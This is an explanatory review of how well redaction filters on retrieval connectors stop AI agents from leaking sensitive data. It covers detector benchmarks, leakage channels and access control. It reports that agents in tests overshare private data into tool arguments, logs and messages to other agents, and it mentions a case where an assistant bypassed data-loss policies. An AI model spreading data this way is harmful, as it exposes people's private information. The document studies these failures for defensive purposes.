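# How well redaction at retrieval connectors prevents data leaks from AI agents

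## What redaction at a connector does and what counts as a leak

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in several steps. Many agents work on an organisation's own material, such as email, shared files, support tickets and customer databases, which they fetch through software called a retrieval connector. This material often contains names, payment details and passwords that the task does not require. Many organisations therefore use redaction at the connector, where a filter removes sensitive text or replaces it with a placeholder before the model reads it. Hospitals have long used much the same techniques to strip names from medical records before sharing them, and companies have long used them in data loss prevention (DLP) products, which detect sensitive data and stop it from leaving the organisation.

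How much leakage a redaction filter prevents depends on where it sits, what it recognises and who the organisation wants to keep the data from.

### The path of data through an agent

In an invented support ticket, Ruth Pellow tells a software company that it charged her twice. She gives her card number and pastes an error message that happens to contain an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service in her name. She adds that she is hard to reach by phone because she is the harbour pilot in a small town, which she names. An employee asks the company's AI support agent to sort out the double charge.

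The model inside the agent reaches the ticket system by writing a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the tool arguments, the values that the tool needs. Model Context Protocol is a common standard for linking models to outside systems. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, describes how a client program sends the call to a server in front of the data source, receives the result, and passes this tool output to the model. The output joins the transcript, the running record of the task that the model rereads at each step.

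Sensitive text therefore stays in the agent's transcript long after the step that fetched it. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case in which an agent ran a routine debugging command that printed the details of a running program, including a raw API key. No user had typed the key, yet it remained in the transcript and went to the model provider on later turns.

Later steps also copy from earlier ones. To refund Pellow, the agent may put her card number into a call to a payment tool, then write a note to the file and an email to her. The Model Context Protocol relies on this copying for harmless purposes. For example, a server can return a shopping basket's identifier and leave the model to carry it into the next call. The mechanism doesn't distinguish a basket number from a card number. *ToolMinimize* (Li, 2026) reports that agents routinely put more private data into tool arguments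 than the tool requires, and that these arguments often go to third-party services.

The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) identifies six channels through which an agent can leak data: the queries it builds, the results it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, what it writes to memory, and its final answer. A connector filter acts directly only on the retrieved results. It protects the other channels indirectly, since an agent cannot pass on a card number that never entered its context. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) argues on these grounds for filtering sensitive fragments before they spread through chained tool calls and intermediate states.

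### Where a filter can sit

An organisation can redact documents when it indexes them (prepares copies for search). This suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer it. But every later task gets the same redacted version, including tasks with a good reason to use the original.

Redaction can happen at retrieval, when the connector returns a result. Either the server or the agent harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, can redact the result. Xia and Park prefer the harness because it can rewrite a tool output before the model provider receives it and restore the real value when a local tool needs it.

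A gateway filter sits further along, just before the model provider, and inspects whole requests. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested filters in this position, where the provider, the application logs and the stored traces all receive the same placeholder text. An answer filter checks the agent's reply before it reaches the user. By then the provider has the whole ticket, and outside tools may have parts of it.

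Strictly speaking, connector redaction means filtering at retrieval. Filtering at indexing also counts, because the connector then returns text that is already redacted. A gateway filter has the same effect on the model's input if it covers tool outputs, so measurements of gateway filters are relevant to connectors too. An answer filter is a different control because it filters the model's output.

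An organisation that has bought or installed "masking" may well have none at its connectors. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware* documents a filter in a framework for building agents. The filter has separate switches for user messages, model output and tool results, and only the switch for user messages is on by default. A developer who keeps the defaults therefore redacts what the employee types but not what the connector fetches. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* describes masking for features such as suggested service replies, but Salesforce disables it for agents.

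### Detecting, deciding and transforming

A redaction filter works in three stages. First, a detector marks stretches of text as sensitive and gives each a type, often with a confidence score. A rule then determines how to treat each marked stretch, and a transformation changes the text accordingly.

The simplest detectors are patterns that describe the shape of a string, and they work well for card numbers. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists what Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit, can find. For card numbers, it lists a pattern plus a checksum, an arithmetic test that most random strings of digits fail. Names have no fixed shape, so Presidio uses a small, specialised language model to find them from context. Detection on Pellow's ticket would work roughly as follows.

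| Item in the ticket | Would a pattern catch it? | Type in Presidio's list | Built-in type in LangChain's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her name | No | Person | None |
| Card number | Yes | Credit card | Credit card |
| Pasted API key | Only a pattern written for that key format | None | None; the developer must supply a pattern |
| Harbour pilot in a small town | No | Location, for the town's name only | None |

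A tool that lists a type of item looks for it but may still miss some instances. A simple way around the weakness with names is to search the text for the name of the person whose record the system is handling, if the system already knows it. Yashwant and colleagues call this the known-entity rule. Pellow is in the company's customer database, so a plain search would find her name, but it would not find the name of a colleague she mentions. In Yashwant and colleagues' test on synthetic résumés, the filter that relied on patterns and this rule missed all 100 referees' names.

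API keys can also be hard to detect when they are embedded in longer text. In Xia and Park's debugging case, the key was inside a longer shell expression, where a scanner that looks only for simple assignments would miss it. A customer who pastes an error message could easily include a key in a similar way.

The deciding stage determines which detections the system acts on and how. In an example from LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, the documentation of a model gateway, an administrator keeps only card detections that score 0.8 or more and chooses whether a detection masks the number or blocks the request. A higher threshold tends to raise precision, the share of flagged items that are truly sensitive, and to lower recall, the share of truly sensitive items that the detector finds. Yashwant and colleagues also needed a list of exceptions because their detector mistook "jack" in "pallet jack"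 for a person.

For the transformation there are four main choices, and they leave different things behind.

- Deletion takes the text out and leaves no trace of what stood there.
- A typed placeholder keeps the kind of thing but not its value. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* does this by default, so a phone number becomes a tag for "phone number".
- A pseudonym is a consistent substitute that whoever holds the key or table can reverse. If Pellow becomes "person 1" wherever her full name appears, the model can still tell that the customer and the cardholder are the same.
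- Paraphrase rewrites the passage at a lower level of detail, for example "the customer works irregular hours".

Pseudonyms can look like real values. SlotGuard replaces a secret key with an invented one of the same format, so that commands containing it remain well formed. LangChain's filter also offers hashing, which turns a value into a fixed code. Its documentation classes this as pseudonymous. No key can turn the code back into the original value, but anyone who can list the likely values, such as all possible phone numbers, can hash each one and look for a match. According to a law firm's summary, Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI*, the US health department's guidance counts a code made by hashing without a secret key as an identifier.

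*RedactionBench* (2026) defines redaction as precise, localised masking and excludes rewriting, such as paraphrase. Rewriting usually takes a generative model, and whoever runs that model receives the raw text. Yet paraphrase is the only one of the four choices that would keep the useful part of the remark about Pellow's job (she is hard to reach) and remove the part that points to her.

### Redaction and access control

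Redaction changes the contents of a document, while access control determines whether a requester may have the document at all. The Model Context Protocol lists these separately, requiring servers to implement access controls and to sanitise tool outputs.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually pure form of access control. The system identifies candidate documents for a query, checks each against a policy, and only then fetches the permitted ones for the model. The check uses the requester's role, the document's label and whether the requester has an assigned relationship with the person concerned. It does not use the document's text or the wording of the request. The order of steps matters because a search engine that ranks sensitive documents before the check can reveal information about them through the ranking alone.

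The gate's decisions matched its policy for all 2,520 combinations of requester and document in a synthetic clinic. This tested the mechanism, and according to the paper, the remaining risk lies in the labels. When language models wrote the labels, they reproduced the list of permitted roles on as few as 23% of documents.

Pellow's ticket shows why an organisation might want both controls. The employee who handles her complaint is entitled to open it, so a correct gate lets the ticket through with the API key still in it. Thornton and colleagues' labels apply to entire documents, so a record with a diagnosis and a billing code passes or fails as a whole. Redaction can remove the key, but it is a poor remedy when an employee should not have had access to the ticket at all, because that employee still sees everything the detector misses. Lahjouji and Colaco call access control the primary control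 because it limits exposure before any leak can occur, and that ordering seems right.

### Who receives the data

Sensitive text leaks when it reaches someone who has no right to it. A leakage figure therefore means little unless we know who received the text, and there are at least four possible recipients.

When the model runs on another company's servers, the model provider receives the transcript. Xia and Park assume that the provider does its job correctly but may retain what it receives. The user may not have the right to see some of the material. The employee needs Pellow's complaint but probably not her full card number. If the support agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent may receive the data too, which increases the number of places where a copy can end up. Data can also reach outsiders, such as the operator of a third-party tool, the reader of a misdirected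 email, or an attacker who has planted instructions in content the agent reads.

A filter can hide data from one recipient and still let another see it. Salesforce's masking replaces a name before the text goes to the outside model and restores it in the reply, so the provider never receives the name but the user, by design, does. An answer filter withholds data from the user but not from the provider. Published measurements also differ in which recipient they consider. Yashwant and colleagues count a leak when a value reaches the model untouched, whereas Lahjouji and Colaco's "direct output leakage" means that the agent states sensitive data to a party not entitled to it. A system that scores zero on one measure could get almost any score on the other.

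Much of this work builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is proper. The theory describes each flow by five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer, including its purpose. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a patient who tells a health-care provider her phone number and medical history to book an appointment. Sending the same facts to her employer would violate the norms of that setting.

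On this view, a detector handles one of the five things, the type of information, and perhaps part of another. Pellow's card number may go to the payment processor for a refund, but not into a summary for the product team. A filter with one rule for card numbers treats both flows the same way, so it handles one of them wrongly. For this reason, *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects to treating contextual integrity as a special case of sanitising prompts.

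Researchers disagree about what should fill the gap. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filtering rules cannot be enough and that the agent must reason about how much information the purpose requires. Thornton and colleagues want accountable people to write the norms, with software outside the model enforcing them. When they asked models to label the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the model and its settings. This inconsistency is a serious problem for leaving the judgement to a model, but an organisation still cannot tell from this result which sentences of a permitted ticket the agent needs.

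### Coverage times recall

Two quantities give a first estimate of what a filter removes. Coverage is the share of sensitive items that pass through the filter at all. Recall, here, is the share of those passing items that the detector finds. If the filter transforms everything it finds, then

share removed = coverage × recall.

In a hypothetical example, an agent's task draws in 100 sensitive items, of which 90 pass through a filter whose detector has a recall of 0.7. The filter removes 90 × 0.7 = 63 items. The remaining 37 are the 10 that never passed through the filter and the 27 that the detector missed. A perfect detector would still leave the 10, while passing all 100 items through the filter with the same detector would leave 30.

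The 37% equals the residual leakage (the share of protected items that still reach someone without a right to them) only if every remaining item reaches such a person. That is a fair assumption for a model provider that receives the whole transcript, but it is probably too pessimistic for a user who reads only the final answer.

Counting each value once, rather than counting every copy, can push the figure the other way. If Pellow's card number appears in three messages and the detector has an independent 0.7 chance of finding each copy, the chance that it finds all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. One surviving copy is enough to disclose the number. Yashwant and colleagues use this stricter method and count a value as leaked if it survives anywhere in the redacted text.

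The arithmetic also doesn't cover deduction, in which a reader works out a removed fact from the remaining text. The Network for Public Health Law (2020), in its guidance on US health-privacy rules, gives a "revealing occupation" as an example of information that identifies a person when combined with other data. A filter could remove Pellow's name, card number and API key, and so catch everything its detector looks for. But if the town's name stays in, as city names do by design in the filters that Yashwant and colleagues tested, a reader can identify Pellow by finding out who the harbour pilot is.

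## How much sensitive data the detectors find

Published recall figures for Microsoft's Presidio detector are as low as 0.07 and as high as 1.00. They differ mainly because the tests cover different types of data, and a filter that finds nearly every Social Security number can miss nearly every diagnosis. In one test of an agent filter, undetected values made up 95.5% of what leaked.

### How each kind of detector works

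A pattern for a US Social Security number might be three digits, two digits and four digits joined by hyphens, and the software flags every string that fits. For some identifiers, a checksum can then weed out strings that match by coincidence. The Luhn check, the usual test for card numbers, doubles every second digit counting back from the end, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total is divisible by 10 for every valid number, but for only about one in ten random strings. Many other identifiers have no checksum, and Microsoft warns that a driving licence number could be any nine-digit number.

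Patterns miss values that people write in unexpected ways. If Ruth Pellow, the customer in the invented support ticket, mistypes one digit of her card number, the checksum fails, and a filter that requires a valid checksum lets the fifteen correct digits through. In *Hardening x402*, Stantchev (2026) ran detectors over 2,000 synthetic payment records of the kind AI agents send when they buy access to a web service. Patterns found every email address, card number, Social Security number and international bank account number. They found 78% of phone numbers, because they missed an international number written without separators, and they found no names.

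Named-entity recognition is the usual way to find names. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a trained model uses neighbouring words, capital letters and punctuation to label each token as part of a person's name, part of a place name, or neither. Adjacent tokens with the same label are then joined into one name. This method can find names that nobody listed in advance, but it works badly when the text offers few of these clues. When Stantchev added Presidio's name model to the patterns, recall on names rose from 0 to only 0.551. Many of the missed names were inside web addresses, in forms such as "john-smith", with no capitals or surrounding sentence. Tool outputs often contain web addresses and file paths, so this weakness affects connectors.

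Detectors also miss names in casual writing. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) found 159 names left in chats that a tutoring platform had redacted with a customised version of Presidio. In examples modelled on those misses, Presidio detected the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and detected the name in "Hi Alex" only when a comma followed the name.

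Hospitals faced the same division between patterns and names decades ago. According to Yashwant and colleagues, the Scrub system of 1996 combined templates with lists of known names, and a rule-based successor from 2008 used dictionaries and context rules. By 2014, systems that mixed rules with statistical models were often near the top in a public contest on clinical notes, and in 2017 neural networks reached high recall without hand-written features. That work covered one kind of document, so it is more useful for understanding where today's designs came from than for predicting how well they will work on a company mailbox.

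A zero-shot entity model, such as the widely used GLiNER, lets the user name the types to look for, like "diagnosis" or "job title", without retraining. The model compares stretches of text with each type name and flags the close matches. The results depend on how the model applies a short label, which may differ from what the organisation meant by it.

Finally, a language model can follow a written policy on what counts as sensitive and return the passages to remove. This lets it take meaning into account. Under the guidelines in *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), "Religion: Hindu" in an employee record discloses something about a person, but the word "religion" in a note on hate-speech policy does not.

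Part of the weakness is in locating the sensitive passages that a model detects. Vats and colleagues found that language models did not always report the positions of these passages reliably, so their software searched the original text for the exact words the model returned. If the model had changed those words, the search could fail, and a working filter of this design would then leave the passage in the text even though the model had detected it.

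### What Presidio's confidence scores mean

Presidio's recognisers, which include patterns, a name model and any that a developer has added, give each result a score between 0 and 1. Nearby words can raise the score, as "card" might beside a long number. Presidio then discards results that score below a threshold. Microsoft sets this threshold to 0 by default, so it removes nothing unless an administrator raises it.

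Stantchev describes the scores as heuristic weights that each recogniser assigns. In his system, a pattern match got 0.85 or 1.0, depending on the checksum. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85 of every 100 such matches are correct, and an administrator who requires a score of at least 0.8 can't assume that at most one in five matches is wrong.

The threshold can also have little effect. When Stantchev raised it from 0.3 to 0.7, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high) fell from 0.899 to 0.898. All the pattern matches and nearly all the detected names scored above 0.7. Lowering the threshold could not have recovered the missing names, because the model had never flagged them.

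Presidio's accuracy depends on how it is configured. According to Microsoft's evaluation guide, the tool is not very accurate in its default ("vanilla") form, and configuring it should improve the F-score by roughly 30%. Test results therefore apply only to the configuration tested, and two organisations that both run Presidio may have quite different filters.

### One tool, two very different results

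*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence on real documents. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages that US tobacco companies had to release through litigation, and researchers use it to test document classifiers. A team of nine people marked the sensitive items by hand and found personal data on 15,956 pages, many of them ordinary résumés, invoices and employment forms. They recorded 2,342 Social Security numbers.

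Larson and Leach used these annotations to compare four detectors on 1,773 documents. Presidio, which is free, detected the Social Security number, an identifier with a fixed format, in 97% of the documents that contained one. The three paid services did worse, with Google's data loss prevention (DLP) product at 93%, Amazon Comprehend at 77% and Microsoft Azure's language service at 70%.

The result covers a narrow task, however. The annotators recorded eleven types of sensitive data, including place of birth, marital status and home address. Social Security number and age were the only types that all four tools supported, and seven types were not supported by any tool. The address detectors could not tell a home address from an employer's, so they flagged every letterhead in the collection. Larson and Leach judged automatic detection unsuitable for cleaning the collection and relied on the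 human annotations.

*REDACT* is a much broader test, with 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages. A language model wrote the records to cover 51 types of personal data in formats such as emails, chat transcripts, support tickets and log entries. Vats and colleagues sorted the types into three tiers of sensitivity and ran five detectors on a sample of 1,000 records.

| Detector | Kind | Overall F1 | Recall on the most sensitive tier |
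|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and named-entity recognition | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Zero-shot entity model | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Model trained to label personal data | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model with written instructions | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model with written instructions | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Most of the gap between 0.97 and 0.07 comes from the contents of that top tier, which includes religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, criminal offences, medical information, allergies and dates of birth. Apart from the dates, these are not names and have no fixed format for a pattern to match. Social Security numbers, card numbers and passwords, which patterns are more likely to catch, are in the middle tier. Language also contributes to the gap, because the tobacco companies' files are American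 business papers, while only one in 25 of REDACT's sampled records is in English.

The scoring rules also make REDACT harsher than a leakage test. A detection counts only if the detector assigns the right type, so a filter that removes a passport number under the label "bank account" gets no credit. REDACT also lists a full name as three items (the full name, the first name and the surname), so a detector with a single label for people may remove all three and get credit for only one. Some of the items to find are existing placeholders such as "[NAME]", which a filter can leave alone without harm. For these reasons, the overall F1 of 0.195 is probably a poor guide to how much text Presidio would leave exposed.

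The 0.07 is harder to dismiss, because name-counting does not affect that tier. The language models' lead is still somewhat uncertain, though. Vats and colleagues point out that generated text may state religion or health more plainly than real people do, which would help a model that relies on meaning. Their two human checkers also agreed less on sorting items into tiers than on any other part of the annotation.

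Language models can be worse than pattern matching at finding some kinds of sensitive data. Larson and Leach cite a separate evaluation, partly on the same scanned pages, in which several language models did worse on Social Security numbers than a pattern-based baseline. A payroll department worried about those numbers could reasonably choose a different detector from a clinic worried about diagnoses. An organisation that handles both probably needs patterns and a language model together.

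### Tuned filters and false alarms

The figure of 1.00 comes from Yashwant and colleagues, who compared four filter designs on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 values to remove. The design that missed every referee's name caught 88.9% of the values. Presidio with added patterns caught all of them, as did two hybrids that used a model only for names and patterns for emails, phone numbers and addresses. The faster hybrid took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, while the language model call that followed took nine seconds, so speed is a weak reason to leave out name recognition.

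The perfect score depended heavily on preparation. Besides the list of exceptions for words such as "jack", the team wrote extra patterns for street addresses, postcodes and dates of birth, and truncated detected names at line breaks. The résumés also all followed one layout and used ten first names, ten surnames and five referees. A filter can do very well on text this regular once someone has fixed its visible mistakes. Yashwant and colleagues expect all their designs to miss some values in messier documents.

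A filter can perform badly when its patterns don't suit the material, as happened with the tutoring chats. Zhou and colleagues judged that the platform's filter had removed something harmless in 65% of the messages it redacted. The platform no longer had the original text to share, so a language model made these judgements from context, while researchers checked samples and corrected its instructions. The team then replaced the real redactions with invented values to create MathEd-PII, a benchmark of 1,000 tutoring sessions.

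On this benchmark, Presidio had a recall of 0.747 and a precision of 0.254, so about three of every four items it flagged were false alarms. It reported 3,386 false dates in text that contained only three real ones, because fractions such as 4/12 look like dates. If the filter removes these numbers, an agent can do little to check a pupil's working.

The date recogniser caused most of the false alarms. Based on the published counts, switching it off alone would have raised precision from 0.254 to about 0.60 and missed at most three real dates. Microsoft recommends removing recognisers that a dataset does not need, so this result is better evidence against Presidio's default settings than against Presidio itself. Even at 0.60, there would be two false alarms for every three correct detections.

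Language models raised far fewer false alarms but did not find noticeably more sensitive data. With basic instructions, Gemini 3 Pro reached a precision of 0.887 and a recall of 0.760. Nearly all the gain came from using a language model. The figures give only weak support for telling the model about the mathematical setting, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise. Marking the mathematical passages raised Gemini's F1 from 0.818 to 0.821, a difference well within the margin of error, and general advice about mathematics lowered it to 0.796. The comparison may somewhat favour language models because one helped to produce the reference labels.

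### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI (2026) describes Privacy Filter, a detector it released in April 2026, as a small language model converted to label text instead of writing it. The model estimates the probability that each token begins, continues or ends an item in one of eight categories, such as private person, account number or secret, or belongs to none of them. A second step picks the most plausible consistent sequence of labels, so that an item cannot, for example, end before it begins. Users can adjust this step to favour recall or precision. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so an organisation can filter its text without first sending the raw version to another company.

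The filter's headline result is a recall of 0.980 and a precision of 0.940 on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six languages. On synthetic medical and legal questions, recall fell to 0.795 and precision to 0.414. Part of that drop occurred because the second dataset counts only the questioner's own details as personal data, while the filter also flags other people's. After further training on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, both figures rose to about 0.96. An organisation with a few hundred well-labelled examples of its own text may therefore gain more from training on them than from switching detectors. Changing what the filter counts as personal data requires retraining anyway, because the model does not accept new definitions while running.

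OpenAI also tested how much the filter relies on hints, using roughly 1,200 short English examples for each condition. Overall recall was 0.863 when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the value, 0.705 when the phrase came after it, and 0.584 with no phrase. For phone numbers, recall fell from 0.919 with a preceding phrase to 0.318 without one. A connector that returns bare database values, perhaps with the column headings far above them, could produce text much like the condition with no phrase.

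The results for credentials vary just as much. In a collection of program code, the filter found 96.5% of the tokens that belonged to credentials, but about a quarter of what it flagged was harmless. In the short English examples, its recall on secrets was 70.8% when a hint came first and 36.1% without one. OpenAI lists unfamiliar key formats and keys split by surrounding code among the secrets the filter is likely to miss. The key in Pellow's pasted error message could fall into either group.

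An outside test of the filter produced lower numbers than the headline figures. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) tested it on 100 synthetic documents from six countries, including payslips, tax forms and invoices. Recall was 0.627, and 24.9% of the true values remained in the text after redaction. That is fewer than the recall would suggest, probably because a detection with slightly wrong boundaries counts as a miss but still breaks up the value. Non-English addresses were the largest source of misses. Using realistic substitutes instead of placeholders did not change the share of values that survived, because a filter can only replace what its detector has found.

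OpenAI states that the model is neither an anonymisation tool nor a compliance certification, and recommends that organisations test it on their own material. The spread between 0.980 and 0.627 supports that recommendation.

### Secrets that have no fixed form

Companies also want to protect merger plans, negotiating positions and unpublished results. These have no checksum, and a list of entity types covers them poorly. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests whether language models can remove such material when a written policy describes it.

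The researchers chose 514 texts with sensitive content, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and paired them with 187 policies. The policies range from narrow ones, such as keeping instructors' names confidential, to ones that cover all strategic business information. They then broke each text into propositions, the smallest pieces of information that a reader could infer from it. For example, one Enron email about an apartment complex yields the proposition that the writer wants a loan that investors don't have to personally guarantee. After redaction, another language model judged which of the 8,053 propositions a reader could still infer.

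In the simplest method, masking, a model picked out the words and phrases that the policy covered, and software removed them. Across eleven models, this eliminated 36% to 52% of the sensitive propositions and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. Larger models did no better. GPT-5 removed 38.9% of the sensitive propositions, while Qwen3-4B, a small open model, removed 51.6%. Jeon and colleagues suggest that masking has reached a ceiling, which is plausible because a sentence with two words missing often still conveys its point.

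Rewriting the text removed more sensitive data. The best result came from GPT-5-mini, which after two rounds had removed 80.9% of the sensitive propositions but kept only 37.6% of the others. That would leave little of the email for an agent that needs it to do its job.

Agents often read text a piece at a time, which can make sensitive data harder to detect. In an additional experiment, GPT-4.1-nano removed 64.1% of sensitive propositions when it received each text all at once, but only 55.2% when it received the text in consecutive chunks. Sometimes only a later passage reveals why an earlier one is sensitive, and by then the filter has already released the earlier one.

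These figures may be slightly pessimistic. The judging model could have seen the Enron emails during its training and remembered a fact that it appeared to infer. In a check, it also wrongly reported 2.6% of deleted propositions as still present. The models tested are no longer the strongest available. But even if newer models halved the number of secrets that remain after the best method, about one in ten would be left, and the test offers no evidence that they would do this without deleting just as much of the other text.

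### Values that appear many times

Even a very good detector often fails to remove every copy of repeated data, as a mediocre one did with the three copies of Pellow's card number. If an email thread contains a name 20 times and the detector has an independent 95% chance of finding each mention, it has about a 64% chance of missing at least one, even though its recall is higher than most of those above.

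Independence is a strong assumption. Pattern matchers and most name models return the same answer for the same text, so they would catch or miss all 20 identical copies in identical surroundings, and the risk of missing any would be 5%. The risk for a real thread is somewhere between these two cases, because the thread repeats a name in greetings, signatures, quoted headers and web addresses, and the tests on names show that these surroundings affect detection.

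Repetition can also help, because a filter that finds one mention of a value can search the rest of the text for exact copies. The full value then remains only if the detector misses every mention. This search adds little work, but it would not catch a misspelling or a first name on its own.

The meaning of a recall figure therefore depends on the unit of measurement. Larson and Leach measured recall by document, which shows whether a tool noticed that a page contained a Social Security number. That is the right measure for someone deciding which pages to withhold. But a redaction filter has to find every copy of the number on the page, and 97% recall by document does not show that it would.

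### What the tests leave out

Much of the evidence comes from synthetic text because researchers can't publish real mailboxes. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether detectors rank the same way on real data. The collections of real text are also limited. The tobacco papers end in 2006, the Enron emails are about as old, and the tutoring chats come from a single platform. None of them contains text that a connector fetched from a company's current systems, where a single tool output may mix a customer's message with code, tables and quoted replies.

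There is little test data for languages other than English. Stantchev's payment records are in English only, and REDACT has just 40 sampled records for each of its 25 languages. The available figures show lower recall in other languages. With a hint before each value, OpenAI's filter had a recall of 0.956 in English, 0.793 in Russian and 0.715 in Turkish. A multinational company that tests its filter on English tickets would overestimate the protection its Turkish customers get.

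The usual scores also give every item the same weight. In a transcript with 99 first names and one administrator password, a detector that misses only the password has the same recall, 0.99, as one that misses only a first name, although missing the password could expose the whole customer database. REDACT's tiers address this in part, but they put passwords in the same tier as names and email addresses, which are far more common and can dominate the tier's score. Reporting recall separately for credentials would avoid the problem, and an organisation can measure it with little effort by planting dummy keys in its own test documents and counting how many the detector misses.

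## Data that miss the filter or spread after it

A filter protects only the data that pass through it. Agents also receive text by routes that have no filter, and they copy what they read into tool arguments, notes, logs and messages to other agents. In one large test, data that the task didn't require appeared in messages between agents more than twice as often as in the answers users saw. Filtering those messages removes much of this leakage, but a filter that doesn't account for the recipient also removes data the recipient needs.

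### Routes that bypass the filter

If the software company in the invented example puts its filter on the ticket connector, the filter does not cover what an employee pastes into the chat or what the agent fetches through a second connector without the same filter. It also does not cover the output of local commands, such as the debugging command that printed an API key in Xia and Park's case.

Filters that search text can also miss data in images. If Ruth Pellow attaches a screenshot of her bank statement, a model that accepts images can read the account number, but the filter can't find it unless other software first converts the image to text. Errors in that conversion can still cause the filter to miss the number.

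A fault in the software that enforces a filter can have the same effect as having no filter. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, summarised emails with confidentiality labels in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though customers had set data loss prevention policies to keep such emails from it. Microsoft said that the error gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible for people's own drafts and sent mail, but the policies still failed to keep the text from the assistant. Better detection would not have helped, because the emails were already labelled.

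Even when every connector has a working filter, data can spread through the rest of the system. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) distinguishes seven channels: tool outputs, tool arguments, messages between agents, shared memory, logs, files that the agents produce, and the final answer. If the connector filter misses the card number in Pellow's ticket and the support agent hands her refund to a billing agent, the number could spread from tool outputs to the other six channels.

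### How much travels between agents

AgentLeak is a set of 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task has a list of private fields, typically 29, and needs about three of them. In the main test, one agent coordinates the work and delegates parts of it to another. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak when a field the task does not need appears in a channel.

In 4,979 runs with five models, data leaked into the final answer 27.2% of the time, into shared memory 46.7% and into messages between agents 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked into the messages or memory but not the answer. The paper describes this as the share of violations that an audit of answers would miss, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Among the runs with a leak, about 60% had a clean answer, so such an audit would miss most of them.

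The models are old, and newer ones may overshare less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates of the five, with leaks in 3.3% of answers and 28.1% of messages. But all five leaked more in messages than in answers, and the likely reason does not depend on the model. An agent that delegates work tends to send the full context of the task, and none of the frameworks the researchers examined filtered these messages by default.

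Many of these leaks would not expose anything to an outsider. El Yagoubi and colleagues say they mainly measure oversharing, which can break data-protection rules and makes a later breach more damaging, and do not claim that each case is a breach. A message between the support agent and the billing agent may reveal nothing to anyone new if both run on the same provider's model inside the same company. It is a disclosure if another company operates the billing agent, or if staff without access to the ticket can read the logs.

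Leaks through tool arguments are more worrying because the arguments often go to outside services. In a smaller test with 100 tasks per model, agents sent unneeded private data to tools in 62% to 86% of tasks. Private data ended up in logs even more often, since logs record the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put private data into tool arguments in 74% of tasks and into logs in 85%.

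On a subset of tasks chosen to test defences, filtering the final answer cut leakage in answers from 48% to 1% but did not change leakage in messages or memory. Telling the agents to protect privacy reduced leakage in answers to 19%, but reduced it in those internal channels by only 6%.

Data also become harder to detect once a model has read them. When El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted leaks by the method that found them, 82% were paraphrases. For example, a diagnosis code might become a remark that the patient is being treated for diabetes. A pattern that matches the code cannot catch the remark. The connector may be the last point at which the data still have their original form, which is a good reason to filter there even if other filters follow.

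### What redacting the internal channels cost

El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a prototype that redacted messages and memory, and tested it on 120 tasks. Leakage through these channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, with most of the loss on tasks where one agent had a legitimate reason to give data to another.

In a separate analysis of 50 tasks, the researchers used stricter settings that stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, and task success fell to between 35% and 65%. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) misreports these success rates as losses. Its review of earlier work states that AgentLeak's blanket redaction lowered task success by 30 to 65 points, but the paper later gives the drop as 4.7 points, which is correct for the prototype. If the 50 tasks had started from the same 78.6%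 success rate, the stricter settings would have lowered it by roughly 14 to 44 points.

The two experiments gave such different results because they tested different rules. AgentLeak calls its prototype blanket redaction, but the prototype did not redact the fields that each channel was allowed to carry. It also used the benchmark's own list of private fields, whereas a real filter has to detect what is private, so both the small loss and the 2.4% leakage come from a filter with unusually good information. An organisation that blocks all sensitive data between its agents should expect a result closer to that of the stricter rule.

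### Why the recipient matters

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that no single rule for names can handle. An agent must pass a new customer's details to two outside partners. The partner that registers the customer needs the contract plan and payment status but must not receive the customer's real name. The delivery partner needs the name and address but must not receive the plan or payment status. A filter that always removes names makes the delivery impossible, while one that always keeps them reveals the customer's real name to the registration partner.

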